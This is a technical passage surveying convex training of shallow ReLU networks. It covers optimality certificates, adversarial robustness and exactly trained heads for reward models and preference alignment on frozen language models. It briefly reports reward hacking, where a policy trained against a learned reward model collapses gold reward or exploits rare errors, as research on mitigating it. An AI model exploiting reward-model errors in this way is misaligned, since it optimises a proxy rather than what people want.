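To recover a network, we turn each non-zero $v_i$ into a unit with $u = v_i/\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$ and $\alpha = \sqrt{\|v_i\|}$, and do the same for each non-zero $w_i$ but make $\alpha$ negative. This leaves the objective value unchanged. Every network corresponds to a point of the convex problem with an equal or lower objective value, and the best such point corresponds to a network. The two problems therefore have the same optimal value as long as the network has at least $m^*$ units, where $m^*$ is the number of non-zero vectors in the convex solution. There is always a solution with at most $n+1$ non-zero vectors.

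Pilanci and Ergen proved the equivalence through duality. The more direct argument above follows *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020), which also shows that every optimal network comes from a solution of the convex problem by splitting and merging units. Any convex loss can replace the squared error, including the logistic loss commonly used to fit reward models to human comparisons.

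### Three points in the plane

Wang and colleagues give an example with three training points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), targets 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. Each point defines a line through the origin in the plane of possible weights, and a unit is on for that point if its weights lie on one side of the line. The three lines cut the plane into six sectors, each with its own pattern: 000, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 111. The other two patterns cannot occur because the third point is the sum of the first two. Each pattern has a $v$ and a $w$ with two coordinates each, so the convex problem has 24 variables.

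The solution has only one non-zero vector, $v = (0.86, -0.79)$, for pattern 101. Its length is 1.17, so the recovered network has a single unit with $u \approx (0.80, -0.73)$ and $\alpha \approx 1.08$. The network computes $\max(0,\, 0.86x_1 - 0.79x_2)$, which gives 0.86, 0 and 0.07 at the three points. Its training objective is 0.129.

Gradient descent can miss this solution. Suppose it starts with one unit that is on only for the second point. The target there is 0, so both the error and the weight decay shrink the unit, and the first point has no effect because the unit is off there. Training ends at the zero network, with an objective of 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that any point where gradient training stops is the global optimum of a smaller convex problem, restricted to the patterns that the network's units already have.

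### Proving that a network is optimal

Duality provides a certificate that no network does better. Take any list $\lambda$ of $n$ numbers, one per training example, such that $|\lambda \cdot (Xu)_+| \le \beta$ for every $u$ of length at most 1. Then the fit of any network, of any width, costs at least

$$\lambda \cdot y - \tfrac12\|\lambda\|^2.$$

The natural choice for $\lambda$ is the list of the network's errors, target minus output. In the example, the errors are (0.141, 0, −0.068). A new unit of length 1 can correlate with them by at most 0.1, which equals $\beta$, if its output weight is positive, and by at most 0.068 if its output weight is negative. The condition therefore holds, and the lower bound is $0.141 - 0.012 = 0.129$. This equals the network's objective, so the three errors are enough to prove that the network is optimal.

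For the zero network, the errors are (1, 0, 0) and the condition fails, because a unit pointing at the first example has a correlation of 1 with them. Multiplying the errors by 0.1 makes them satisfy the condition and gives a lower bound of 0.095. The best objective therefore lies between 0.095 and 0.5, though the bound doesn't show how to improve the network. Pilanci and Ergen note that this use of the dual problem can bound how far any trained network is from the optimum.

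Wang and colleagues turn the optimality conditions into a general test. It rescales and merges a network's units until there is at most one for each pattern and sign, then checks whether the resulting vectors satisfy the conditions for a minimum of the convex problem. If the rank of the data (the number of independent directions in which the examples vary, at most $d$) is fixed, the test takes time polynomial in the number of examples. But it must check a condition for every pattern, including those the network doesn't use, so it is practical only if there are few patterns.

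### Counting and sampling patterns

For $n$ examples of rank $r$, the number of patterns is at most

$$P \le 2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Points in general position reach this number if we count only patterns with full-dimensional cones. Three points in the plane give $2(1 + 2) = 6$ patterns. A thousand points of rank 10 give about $5 \times 10^{21}$ patterns, and with ten coordinates per vector, the convex problem has about $10^{23}$ variables.

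Pilanci and Ergen bound the solving time by a multiple of $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$. This is polynomial in $n$ for fixed rank $r$, whereas the best earlier exact method took time exponential in the number of hidden units. But for the thousand points, the bound is about $10^{66}$ steps. The exponential dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across an image, so the relevant rank is the filter's. For a 3 × 3 filter, this rank is at most 9 however large the image is, but the exponent $3r$ can still be 27.

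In practice, researchers sample patterns by drawing random weight vectors and recording the pattern of each, then solve the convex problem with only those patterns. The solution is still a real network, so its objective value is an upper bound on the true optimum. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses this approach. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) extends the method to networks that communicate in pulses, and notes that such reformulations are exact only over the complete set of patterns. Researchers can instead assume that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of possible patterns, according to *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025).

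How much sampling loses is the subject of Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*. They assume that the entries of $X$ are independent Gaussian noise, that $n/d$ is a constant of at least 1, and that $d$ is large. If the number of sampled patterns is at least proportional to the larger of $m^*$ and $\log n$, then with high probability

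$$p^* \le \tilde p \le C\sqrt{\log 2n}\; p^*,$$

where $p^*$ is the true optimum, $\tilde p$ is the optimum over the sampled patterns, and $C$ is a constant.

The proof first drops the cone constraints and shows that sampling then worsens the solution by only a constant factor. The resulting vectors may lie outside their cones, so the proof writes each one as the difference of two vectors inside its cone. In a narrow cone, those two vectors may have to be very long, which makes the penalty large. For Gaussian data, the cones are wide enough to limit the increase in the penalty to a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$.

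This was the first polynomial-time approximation guarantee for such networks with weight decay, but the constants are large. With $n = d = 1{,}000$, the proof allows the step back into the cones alone to multiply the objective by about 550. Kim and Pilanci's experiment gave a much better result. With 300 examples in 10 dimensions, the exact problem has about $30^{10}$ variables, but a sampled problem of width about 30 came close to the best objective. They also prove that ordinary gradient training from a random start comes within the same $\sqrt{\log n}$ factor if fewer than half of the initial patterns change during training. So under these assumptions, sampled convex training has no stronger guarantee than the method it would replace.

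In *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*, Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2022) make no assumption about the data, but their guarantee is weaker. It limits the probability that one more random pattern would lower the objective, but not how much lower the objective could go. In their test with 40 points in the plane, the loss levelled off at 128 sampled patterns. They compare this with an upper bound of 11,239, but the exact formula gives only 80 patterns, or 1,562 if the data include a constant coordinate, so the sample may have covered much of the full set.

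Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, warn that convex programs using sampled patterns are sensitive to which patterns are chosen and can give much worse solutions than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. It is safer to train a network with SGD first and use its patterns, because the convex problem then includes that network among its candidates and its solution therefore can't be worse. This guarantees only the best network with those patterns, and a better one may exist with others.

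### Deeper networks and other convex forms

A second ReLU layer multiplies the number of patterns, because each pattern in the second layer depends on the patterns and signs in the first. Ergen and Pilanci's *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) derives an exact convex form for a model that adds the outputs of several small networks, each with two ReLU layers. If the first layer of each network has $m_1$ units and the data has rank $r$, the bound on the solving time grows as $n^{3(m_1+1)r}$. For seven units and data of rank 9, the exponent is 216.

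The architecture is also restricted, with only one unit in the second ReLU layer of each small network. The derivation limits the size of the first-layer weights instead of applying ordinary weight decay. Ergen and Pilanci acknowledge that the resulting model is closer in expressive power to a standard network with one hidden layer than to one with two. They leave convex forms for deeper networks as an open problem. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) notes that the construction relies on the activation's output scaling with its input, as a ReLU's does, and does not readily extend to smooth functions such as the sigmoid or GELU.

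Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, give an exact convex form that avoids listing patterns and whose size does not depend on the network's width. The difficulty is now in one constraint, which requires a matrix to be a sum of products $aa^\top$, where each vector $a$ has no negative entries. The set of such matrices is convex, but optimising over it is NP-hard, so convexity alone does not make a problem tractable.

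Prakhya and colleagues replace the difficult set with a larger, easier one. Optimizing over the larger set gives a lower bound on the true optimum in polynomial time, but it can still be slow. On 1,000 handwritten digits reduced to 20 features each, the solver took between 18 and 43 hours, depending on the weight decay. The resulting networks classified 78–79% of test digits correctly, compared with 80–82% for networks trained with SGD.

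### An optimal fit can still behave badly

The main objection to exact training is that it guarantees the best solution only for the training data, whereas a specification also covers inputs outside that data. Suppose the three-point network above must never score more than 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.5. Its weights are provably optimal, but it scores 1.29 at (1.5, 0).

Optimal training also doesn't make such failures easier to find, because the training problem is convex in the weights, while verification is a search over inputs. The recovered network is an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues proved that verifying networks of this class is coNP-hard. The cone constraints fix whether each unit is active at the training examples, but not between them.

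A shallow network can be convex in its input and also have a convex training problem. Deleting every $w_i$ from the convex program leaves only units with positive output weights, so the trained network is an ICNN and can fit only convex functions.

A lower training objective may not improve accuracy on new data. Ergen and Pilanci compared convex training with SGD on six small public datasets of 16 to 120 examples. The convex method reached a lower training objective on all six and a lower test error on five. On the sixth, a fertility dataset, its objective was 0.122 compared with 0.125 for SGD, but its test error was 0.51 compared with 0.36.

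Bai and colleagues found a more serious failure when they trained networks to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. Standard convex training reduced the objective to 0.007, compared with 0.315 for SGD, and produced a network that was slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 10, the convex network classified only 0.4% of images correctly, compared with 46% for the SGD network. Better optimisation produced a much more fragile classifier because the objective did not reward robustness.

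Exact training is still useful for diagnosis. When a conventionally trained network performs badly, its developers often can't tell whether the goal was unattainable or the training got stuck. A proof of optimality rules out the second explanation, so developers can look instead at the data, the loss or the architecture. If a reward model trained this way scored bad behaviour highly, its developers would know that more training on the same comparisons wouldn't help.

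### Putting robustness into the objective

Supporters of convex training reply that if the objective determines what is guaranteed, it should include the desired behaviour. Adversarial training does this by minimising the worst loss that an attacker could cause with a small change to each training example. It usually alternates between searching for harmful changes and adjusting the weights, and neither step is guaranteed to find the best solution.

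Bai and colleagues make both searches exact for a restricted set of networks. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, then $x \cdot v$ can change by at most $\varepsilon\|v\|_1$, where $\|v\|_1$ is the $\ell_1$ norm of $v$. They therefore strengthen the cone constraints to

$$(2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1,$$

and likewise for $w_i$, so that no unit switches anywhere in the box of possible changes around a training example. The network is then linear on each box. If its slope around example $x_k$ is $\theta_k$ and the correct label $y_k$ is 1 or −1, the lowest margin in the box is exactly

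$$y_k\, x_k\cdot\theta_k - \varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1.$$

This expression can go directly into a convex loss. A positive value proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the box, so this form of training also verifies behaviour. The constraints exclude networks whose units switch on or off inside a box, and some of those networks may be better. The convex problem therefore gives an upper bound on the optimum of adversarial training rather than an exact reformulation of it.

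The photograph experiment used 600 images, each reduced to 147 numbers, with 36 sampled patterns and networks of at most 72 hidden units. The table gives average accuracy over seven runs. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that increase the loss.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79.6% | 45.6% |
| Standard convex training | 81.0% | 0.4% |
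| SGD with PGD adversarial training | 76.6% | 62.4% |
| Convex adversarial training | 78.4% | 66.8% |

Convex adversarial training also reached a lower robust objective than the gradient version, 0.65 against 0.82, even though it searched a restricted set of networks. So the gradient method had stopped well short of the optimum. But the proofs cover only boxes around training examples. The 66.8% is the share of images on which one attack failed, and a stronger attack might succeed on some of those.

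Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, obtain an exact reformulation by replacing the ReLU with a quadratic approximation, $0.09z^2 + 0.5z + 0.47$. A network with one hidden layer then computes a quadratic function of its input, whatever its width. The lowest value of a quadratic on a ball can be computed exactly, even if the quadratic is not convex, because the condition that every point in the ball scores at least a given amount is equivalent to a single matrix inequality. Adversarial training of this network therefore becomes a convex problem with the same optimum as the original, and a related problem gives the exact distance from any example to the decision boundary. Training and verification are both tractable here only because the network can represent nothing more complicated than a quadratic.

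On a breast-cancer dataset, the robust and standard versions of this network both classified 99.3% of unaltered test cases correctly. Under the largest attack, the robust version was 76% accurate and the standard version 15%. On radar data, the robust version was less accurate than the standard one on unaltered cases (80% versus 83%) but more accurate under the largest attack (65% versus 52%). These attacks took a single gradient step, which is a weaker test than PGD.

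Kuelbs and colleagues also retrained the last two layers of a large image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. With ReLUs and the full training set, accuracy under the largest attack rose from 17% to 40%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94% to 92%. With 1% of the training data, the ReLU version was no more robust than the standard classifier, but the quadratic version reached 31%. To work at this scale, they sampled 500 patterns for the ReLU version and replaced its cone constraints with penalties, so a solution can violate the constraints slightly. The method also accounts only for changes to the features that enter the last two layers, so it proves nothing about changes to the pixels.

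Yin and Lesage-Landry penalise a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant to control its behaviour beyond the training examples. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, but a matrix inequality gives an upper bound. They start from a trained network, fix its output weights, activation patterns and some auxiliary variables, and solve a convex problem for the remaining weights. The starting network is a candidate solution to this problem, so no round can raise the training objective. On some datasets, the resulting networks were both more accurate and more robust to PGD attacks.

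The Lipschitz penalty invalidates one step of the original derivation. Merging two units with the same pattern never increases weight decay, but it can increase the Lipschitz bound, so the program must allow several units per pattern. Yin and Lesage-Landry also give up the claim to have found the best network overall, since other patterns or output weights might do better. In exchange, they get a certificate that holds at every input, including those far from the training data.

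## The case for exactly trained heads on frozen features

Exact training is practical only for shallow networks, so nobody can train a whole language model that way. Developers can instead keep a large pretrained network fixed, or "frozen", and train only a small final stage, called a head. The head's inputs are the features from the large network's last layer, which are 4,096 numbers for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The large network supplies most of the expressive power, and because its features no longer change, fitting the head can be a convex problem.

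### A linear head and its exact certificate

The simplest head scores the feature vector $h$ with a weighted sum, $s(h) = u \cdot h + b$, and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Fitting $u$ and $b$ by logistic regression is a convex problem. Fitting a linear reward model to human comparisons is also convex under the usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model. This model sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at $\sigma(s(h_A) - s(h_B))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and training raises the probability of the choices people made. The difference in scores is $u \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, so this is logistic regression too.

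A linear function is its own tangent plane, so the tangent-plane certificate for convex networks applies here with nothing lost. If $\|u\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, the class stays the same under any change $\delta$ to the features with

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{|s(h)|}{\|u\|_*}.$$

For $u = (3, -4)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (2, 0.5)$, the score is 4 and $u$ has Euclidean length 5, so the certified radius is 4/5 = 0.8. A step of 0.8 directly against $u$ leads to (1.52, 1.14), where the score is zero, so no larger radius is possible. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the radius is 4/7, about 0.57. With several classes, the same formula applies to the top class's score minus each other class's score, and the smallest result is the radius.

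A linear function is both convex and concave, so a linear head yields certificates for both classes, whereas an ICNN yields them for only one. For a preference between two responses, the margin is the difference between their scores. If the features of each response can move by up to $\rho$, the preference holds as long as $2\rho\|u\|_*$ is less than the margin.

A box of feature vectors is just as easy to check. The lowest score in the box occurs where every feature with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every feature with a negative weight is at its upper limit, so one pass through the features finds it. Kezins and colleagues used this kind of shortcut to find counterexamples in guardrail classifiers. Their classifiers end in a sigmoid, which preserves the order of the scores, so checking the worst point is enough to check the whole region.

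Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove these certificates for a case in which they also cover changes to the input. Their features are a linear projection of an image, $h = Wx$, so the score is linear in the pixels and the certified radius in pixel space is $|s|/\|W^\top u\|_*$. They recommend sparse projections, in which each feature depends on only a few pixels, because these tend to reduce the divisor. This increases the radius unless $|s|$ shrinks by at least the same factor. A language model is far from linear, so a certificate for its head covers only changes to the features.

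### Bounds on reward-model heads

Reward models could benefit from such guarantees. *reWordBench* (2025) tested leading reward models on inputs rewritten in ways that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking. Accuracy fell substantially even after minor changes, sometimes to well below chance.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) derive a certificate for the linear head of a reward model, letting the head's weights change while holding the features fixed. A reward model only estimates what people want, so they ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to reverse a training step.

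During training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the sign determines the direction of the update. With head weights $w$, the advantage of response $j$ is $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. To reverse its sign, the weights would have to move by at least

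$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

For example, if a response has an advantage of 0.6 and its features lie at a distance of 2 from the average, its radius is 0.3.

Their training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives the advantage's worst value if the weights can move by up to $\varepsilon$. Responses with fragile signs therefore count for less, and a response whose radius $\Delta_j$ is below $\varepsilon$ counts in the opposite direction. The method resets $\varepsilon$ for each batch so that a chosen share of the responses have radii below it.

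Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO in six settings, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate against human-written responses in five of them. For summaries by Pythia 1B, a small language model, its win rate was 60%, compared with 21% for the unmodified training method and 47% for the best rival. In the sixth setting, which used Qwen2.5 1.5B, its win rate was 66%, about the same as the unmodified method's, while a rival reached 78%.

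A stable sign may still be wrong. Even with SignCert-PO, the reward model was only about 60% accurate on the policy's own responses, measured against the gold model. The certificate also covers only the head, although Ono and colleagues trained the rest of the reward model too. When they perturbed all of its weights, responses with larger head radii kept their signs more often (the rank correlation was 0.72), but this is not guaranteed. When they set a very weak penalty for drifting from the original policy, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

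*VeriBound* (2026) gives a statistical bound for reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning and learn from labels produced by formal verification tools. With high probability, the bound limits a model's average error on new tasks, based on how accurate the labels are and how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks. But a low average error gives little protection when training pushes a policy towards the rare inputs on which the reward model is wrong.

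### What COALA trains

A two-layer head can represent more functions than a linear one. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci train such a head on a frozen language model using the convex methods from the previous section. Their method, COALA, uses the language model to turn the preferred and rejected responses into features, then trains the head in two stages.

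The first stage trains a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. It samples activation patterns and solves the resulting convex program with a squared-error loss. The solver uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a large convex problem into smaller ones and solves them in turn.

The second stage freezes the hidden weights $\Theta_1$ as well and retrains only the output weights $\theta_2$, by minimising the average of

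$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-\beta\, y\, \theta_2 \cdot (\Theta_1 h)_+ + \gamma\big)\Big).$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 or −1), $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is an offset that increases the required margin. For each example, $(\Theta_1 h)_+$ is now a fixed list of numbers, so this is logistic regression.

The guarantee of global optimality applies to each training stage separately. The first stage has a global optimum for squared error over the sampled patterns. The second has one over $\theta_2$, given the language model, the hidden weights and the training pairs. There is no proof that the two stages together find the best two-layer head for the preference loss, because the hidden weights come from a different loss. The guarantee also doesn't cover the language model, whose weights never change.

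Feng and Pilanci call the loss from sampling patterns negligible, citing a theorem by Kim and Pilanci that covers only random Gaussian data, which language-model features are not. They prove a convergence rate for the second stage with accelerated gradient descent, but in practice they use AdamW, a general-purpose optimiser, according to the project page, Stanford University's *COALA* (2026).

An optimal head can still classify poorly, because it can't extract information that the frozen features lack. With features from Llama-3.1-8B, the first-stage head classified 90% of examples correctly on IMDb film reviews, 71% on tutoring conversations, and 58% on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset where guessing would give about 50%. Training the head with AdamW instead gave 87%, 69% and 51%, so the convex solver improved accuracy on all three datasets.

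### How the head affects the text

The head outputs the probability of a preference. Feng and Pilanci make clear that this is not a probability distribution over text, so the head can't generate text itself. The frozen language model still does that, and the head influences what it generates.

In the procedure described in an appendix, the language model shortlists five candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word). The software appends each candidate to the text so far, computes the features of the result and scores them with the head. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, uses them to reweight the model's probabilities, and samples a token. It makes this adjustment once every five tokens.

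Feng and Pilanci may not have produced the reported text this way. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they write that the method selects the highest-scoring continuation, which differs from sampling. They also give no value for the setting that controls how strongly the head's scores count. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the result is due to the head.

The training guarantee also applies less directly to this procedure. The head was trained on complete responses but here scores unfinished ones, and the rescaling discards the size of the margin. The best candidate always gets 1 and the worst 0, even if their original scores were almost equal.

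### Results for COALA

The experiments cover six language models, from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). The four datasets are UltraFeedback, IMDb, HelpSteer and EduFeedback. HelpSteer contains human ratings of helpfulness. Feng and Pilanci built EduFeedback from 26,621 tutoring conversations generated by GPT-4o, treating the tutor's immediate reply to a question as the preferred response and a later reply from the same conversation as the rejected one. A head could do well on these pairs just by recognising which reply answers the question.

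The main alternative to an exactly trained head is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the language model itself so that preferred responses become more likely relative to a fixed reference model. DPO is an imperfect baseline because its loss can fall while the trained model still prefers the wrong answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this can happen if the reference model favours those answers strongly enough.

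COALA's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute than DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, it used 1,805 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), 17.6% of the 10,253 that DPO used. The share was 17.0% on Mistral-7B and 35% on the much smaller GPT-2. COALA ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while the DPO experiments used a data-centre card with 40 GB.

Feng and Pilanci measured answer quality with AlpacaEval2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of wins, corrected for answer length, with the standard deviation over three runs. The last column shows models that had ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations but no preference training.

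| Model | Training data | COALA | DPO | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | EduFeedback | 24.6 ± 0.3 | 24.2 ± 1.2 | 6.8 ± 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | IMDb | 24.9 ± 1.5 | 24.3 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 20.8 ± 1.4 | 17.7 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 1.3 |
| Dolphin-2.6-7B | EduFeedback | 40.8 ± 0.2 | 34.7 ± 0.8 | 17.4 ± 0.4 |
| Dolphin-2.6-7B | IMDb | 39.7 ± 0.4 | 33.9 ± 0.7 | 16.2 ± 0.2 |
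| Dolphin-2.6-7B | UltraFeedback | 31.6 ± 0.3 | 26.4 ± 0.7 | 14.9 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | EduFeedback | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 40.7 ± 0.1 | 10.9 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IMDb | 27.6 ± 0.3 | 21.8 ± 0.3 | 8.2 ± 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 20.6 ± 0.1 | 18.9 ± 0.3 | 7.4 ± 0.3 |

COALA has the highest average in every row, but on Mistral-7B its lead is within the spread for two of the datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B with EduFeedback, its lead is 0.2 points, and without the length correction DPO is slightly ahead. The spreads cover only the variation between runs. Feng and Pilanci report averaging each setting over twenty questions per judge, so changing the questions could well affect the scores more than repeating the runs. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, adding COALA lowered the score of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on EduFeedback from 8.1 to 6.9 out of 10.

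In the human study, 107 volunteers from a deep-learning class and the technology industry chose among four answers to each question without knowing which method had produced each. On tutoring questions, they chose COALA's answer 39.1% of the time (± 9.2 points, a 95% interval) and DPO's 28.8% (± 8.6), so the intervals overlap. When asked for the most positive film review, they chose COALA's 42.7% of the time (± 9.4) and DPO's 24.8% (± 8.2), and the intervals do not quite overlap. Feng and Pilanci calculated the intervals as if each volunteer had given a single answer, although the survey had 25 questions per topic, so the intervals don't reflect how much the result depends on the questions.

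Feng and Pilanci describe two cases in which frozen features fall short. In the first, the features don't encode what distinguishes the preferred response, such as a nuance of creative style. The 58% accuracy on UltraFeedback may be an example. In the second, the task requires the model to write in a fundamentally different way, which a head that only steers the existing model can't bring about.

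These measurements are all averages over test questions, not verification results. Feng and Pilanci don't state a specification or prove a lower bound on the margin over any set of inputs. Verifying the head could also be slow, even in feature space, because it belongs to the class of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that Froese and colleagues proved hard to verify.

### A certificate from the training penalty

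A two-layer head has a quick certificate, though a looser one than a linear head has. Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026) derive it in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* for a head that detects which language someone is speaking. Speech recognisers such as Whisper first guess the language and then transcribe in it, so a wrong guess can ruin the whole transcript. Whisper-Small, the smallest version tested, recognised Malaysian-accented English as English only 61% of the time. The new head averages the features that Whisper's frozen encoder computes over a recording, then uses the average to score each language.

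Write the scores as $f(h) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, u_j \cdot h)$, where $a_j$ lists unit $j$'s output weights for all the languages. Moving $h$ by $\delta$ changes the unit's output by at most $\|u_j\|\|\delta\|$. Any one language's score therefore changes by at most $B\|\delta\|$, where

$$B = \sum_j \|a_j\|\,\|u_j\|.$$

The margin is the difference between two scores, which may move in opposite directions, so it falls by at most $2B\|\delta\|$. The predicted language can't change as long as

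$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\text{margin}}{2B}.$$

In the convex program, every non-zero vector $v_i$ or $w_i$ corresponds to a unit whose output weight is 1 or −1, so $B$ is the sum of the vectors' lengths. If there are several languages, each has its own vectors, and $B$ includes the lengths of all of them. This sum is the penalty that training already keeps small, so the solution comes with a bound on its Lipschitz constant.

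The ICNN that scored files in an earlier example, $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 2\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, shows how loose the bound can be. Its two units contribute $\sqrt2$ and $2\sqrt2$, so $B$ is about 4.24. With a single score and a threshold at zero, the divisor is $B$ rather than $2B$, which gives a radius of 1.5/4.24, or about 0.35, at the point (1, 0.5). The tangent plane gave a radius of 0.474, and the true distance is 0.5. Calculating $B$ this way assumes that all the units could push the score in the same direction at once, which becomes less realistic as the number of units grows.

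The certificate doesn't depend on exact training, since anyone can compute $B$ from the final weights of any network with one hidden layer. An exact solution adds a proof that no other head with the same patterns has a better combination of fit and penalty. Feng and colleagues stopped their solver after six iterations, so their heads may not have reached that optimum, but the certificate is still valid.

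The paper reports no measured radii, so the size of the certified regions is unknown. Feng and colleagues define the radius in feature space because a radius for the audio itself would also have to be divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant. They say global bounds on that constant may be "highly pessimistic" for deep transformers. Even a radius in feature space would be hard to interpret without measuring how far a change of accent moves the features.

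The table shows each method's accuracy in identifying speech as English, Chinese, Indonesian, Malay or Hindi, using the features of three speech recognisers.

| Language detector | Whisper-Small | Whisper-Large-V3 | MMS-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 71.5% | 80.3% | 67.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 93.9% | 95.0% | 56.5% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 77.4% | 96.1% | 86.1% |
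| Two-layer head, convex training | 97.2% | 98.1% | 97.0% |

The convex head reduced the word error rate on Whisper-Small from 139% to 32%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words.) Training took 64 seconds, compared with 840 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network has 256 hidden units, enough to reproduce a linear classifier, so its poor result on Whisper-Small probably reflects how it was trained rather than what it could represent. In a separate test on English and Chinese, the ordinary network overtook the convex head with 10,000 training samples per language, scoring 98.6% to the convex head's 96.9%.

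A linear support vector machine also has a convex training problem, and it has the exact certificate. On the two Whisper models, it came within about three points of the two-layer head, so a developer who cares most about certified radii might well prefer it. On MMS-1B, it was less accurate than the built-in detector, and the extra layer was necessary.

The formula for $B$ also applies to COALA's head, where $B$ is the sum over hidden units of $|\theta_{2j}|$ times the length of the unit's weight vector, but Feng and Pilanci don't compute it. Their second-stage loss contains no penalty on $\theta_2$, so it does nothing to keep $B$ small. The hidden weights are fixed at that stage, so $B$ is a convex function of $\theta_2$. Adding $B$ to the loss would limit the head's sensitivity and keep the training problem convex.

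## The case for policies that end in a solvable problem

Unlike the heads in the previous section, which score text that another model has written, a policy has to choose an action itself. It often chooses from a continuous range of speeds, angles or valve settings, so it can't try every option. If its last step is a convex optimisation problem, a solver can find the action with the highest learned reward in the current state and prove that no other action scores higher. Designers can also use this step to keep every action within stated limits, whatever the rest of the network proposes.

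### Finding the best action

Many policies rely on a value function $Q(s, a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The policy should take the action with the highest value, but if $Q$ is an ordinary network, it can have many local peaks across the possible actions. Amos and colleagues therefore model $-Q$ with a partially input-convex network. This makes $Q$ concave in the action, like an upside-down bowl, while letting it depend on the state in any way.

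The network has two paths. One is an ordinary network that takes only the state. The other takes the action, and its weights from layer to layer are non-negative, as in an ICNN. The state path can shift the values in the action path, multiply them by non-negative factors, and change the weights on the action itself. In any given state, these contributions are constants, so the network is an ICNN in the action.

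Suppose a delivery robot chooses a speed $a_1$ between 0 and 0.8 and a turning rate $a_2$ between 0 and 1. In its current state, the learned reward is

$$R(a) = 2a_1 + a_2 - 3\max(0,\, a_1 + a_2 - 1),$$

where the last term penalises sharp turns at speed. To find the best action, replace the ReLU with a variable $z$ and maximise $2a_1 + a_2 - 3z$ subject to $z \ge 0$, $z \ge a_1 + a_2 - 1$ and the limits on the action. This linear program has its maximum at (0.8, 0.2), where the reward is 1.8.

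The dual problem proves that no action does better. Take any number $\lambda$ between 0 and 3. The two constraints on $z$ give $3z \ge \lambda z \ge \lambda(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$, so every action satisfies

$$R(a) \le (2 - \lambda)a_1 + (1 - \lambda)a_2 + \lambda.$$

The right-hand side is linear, so its maximum over the permitted actions is easy to find. It is 2.6 for $\lambda = 0$ and 3 for $\lambda = 3$. For $\lambda = 1$ it is $0.8 + 1 = 1.8$, which equals the reward at (0.8, 0.2).

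The bound is useful even if the solver stops early. The action (0.6, 0.3) earns 1.5, so the robot can gain at most 0.3 by searching further. For a learned reward, the bound limits how high a policy could score with an action its designers never considered. But each bound covers only one state, because the network is unrestricted in the state. It also limits only the learned reward, which may differ from what people want.

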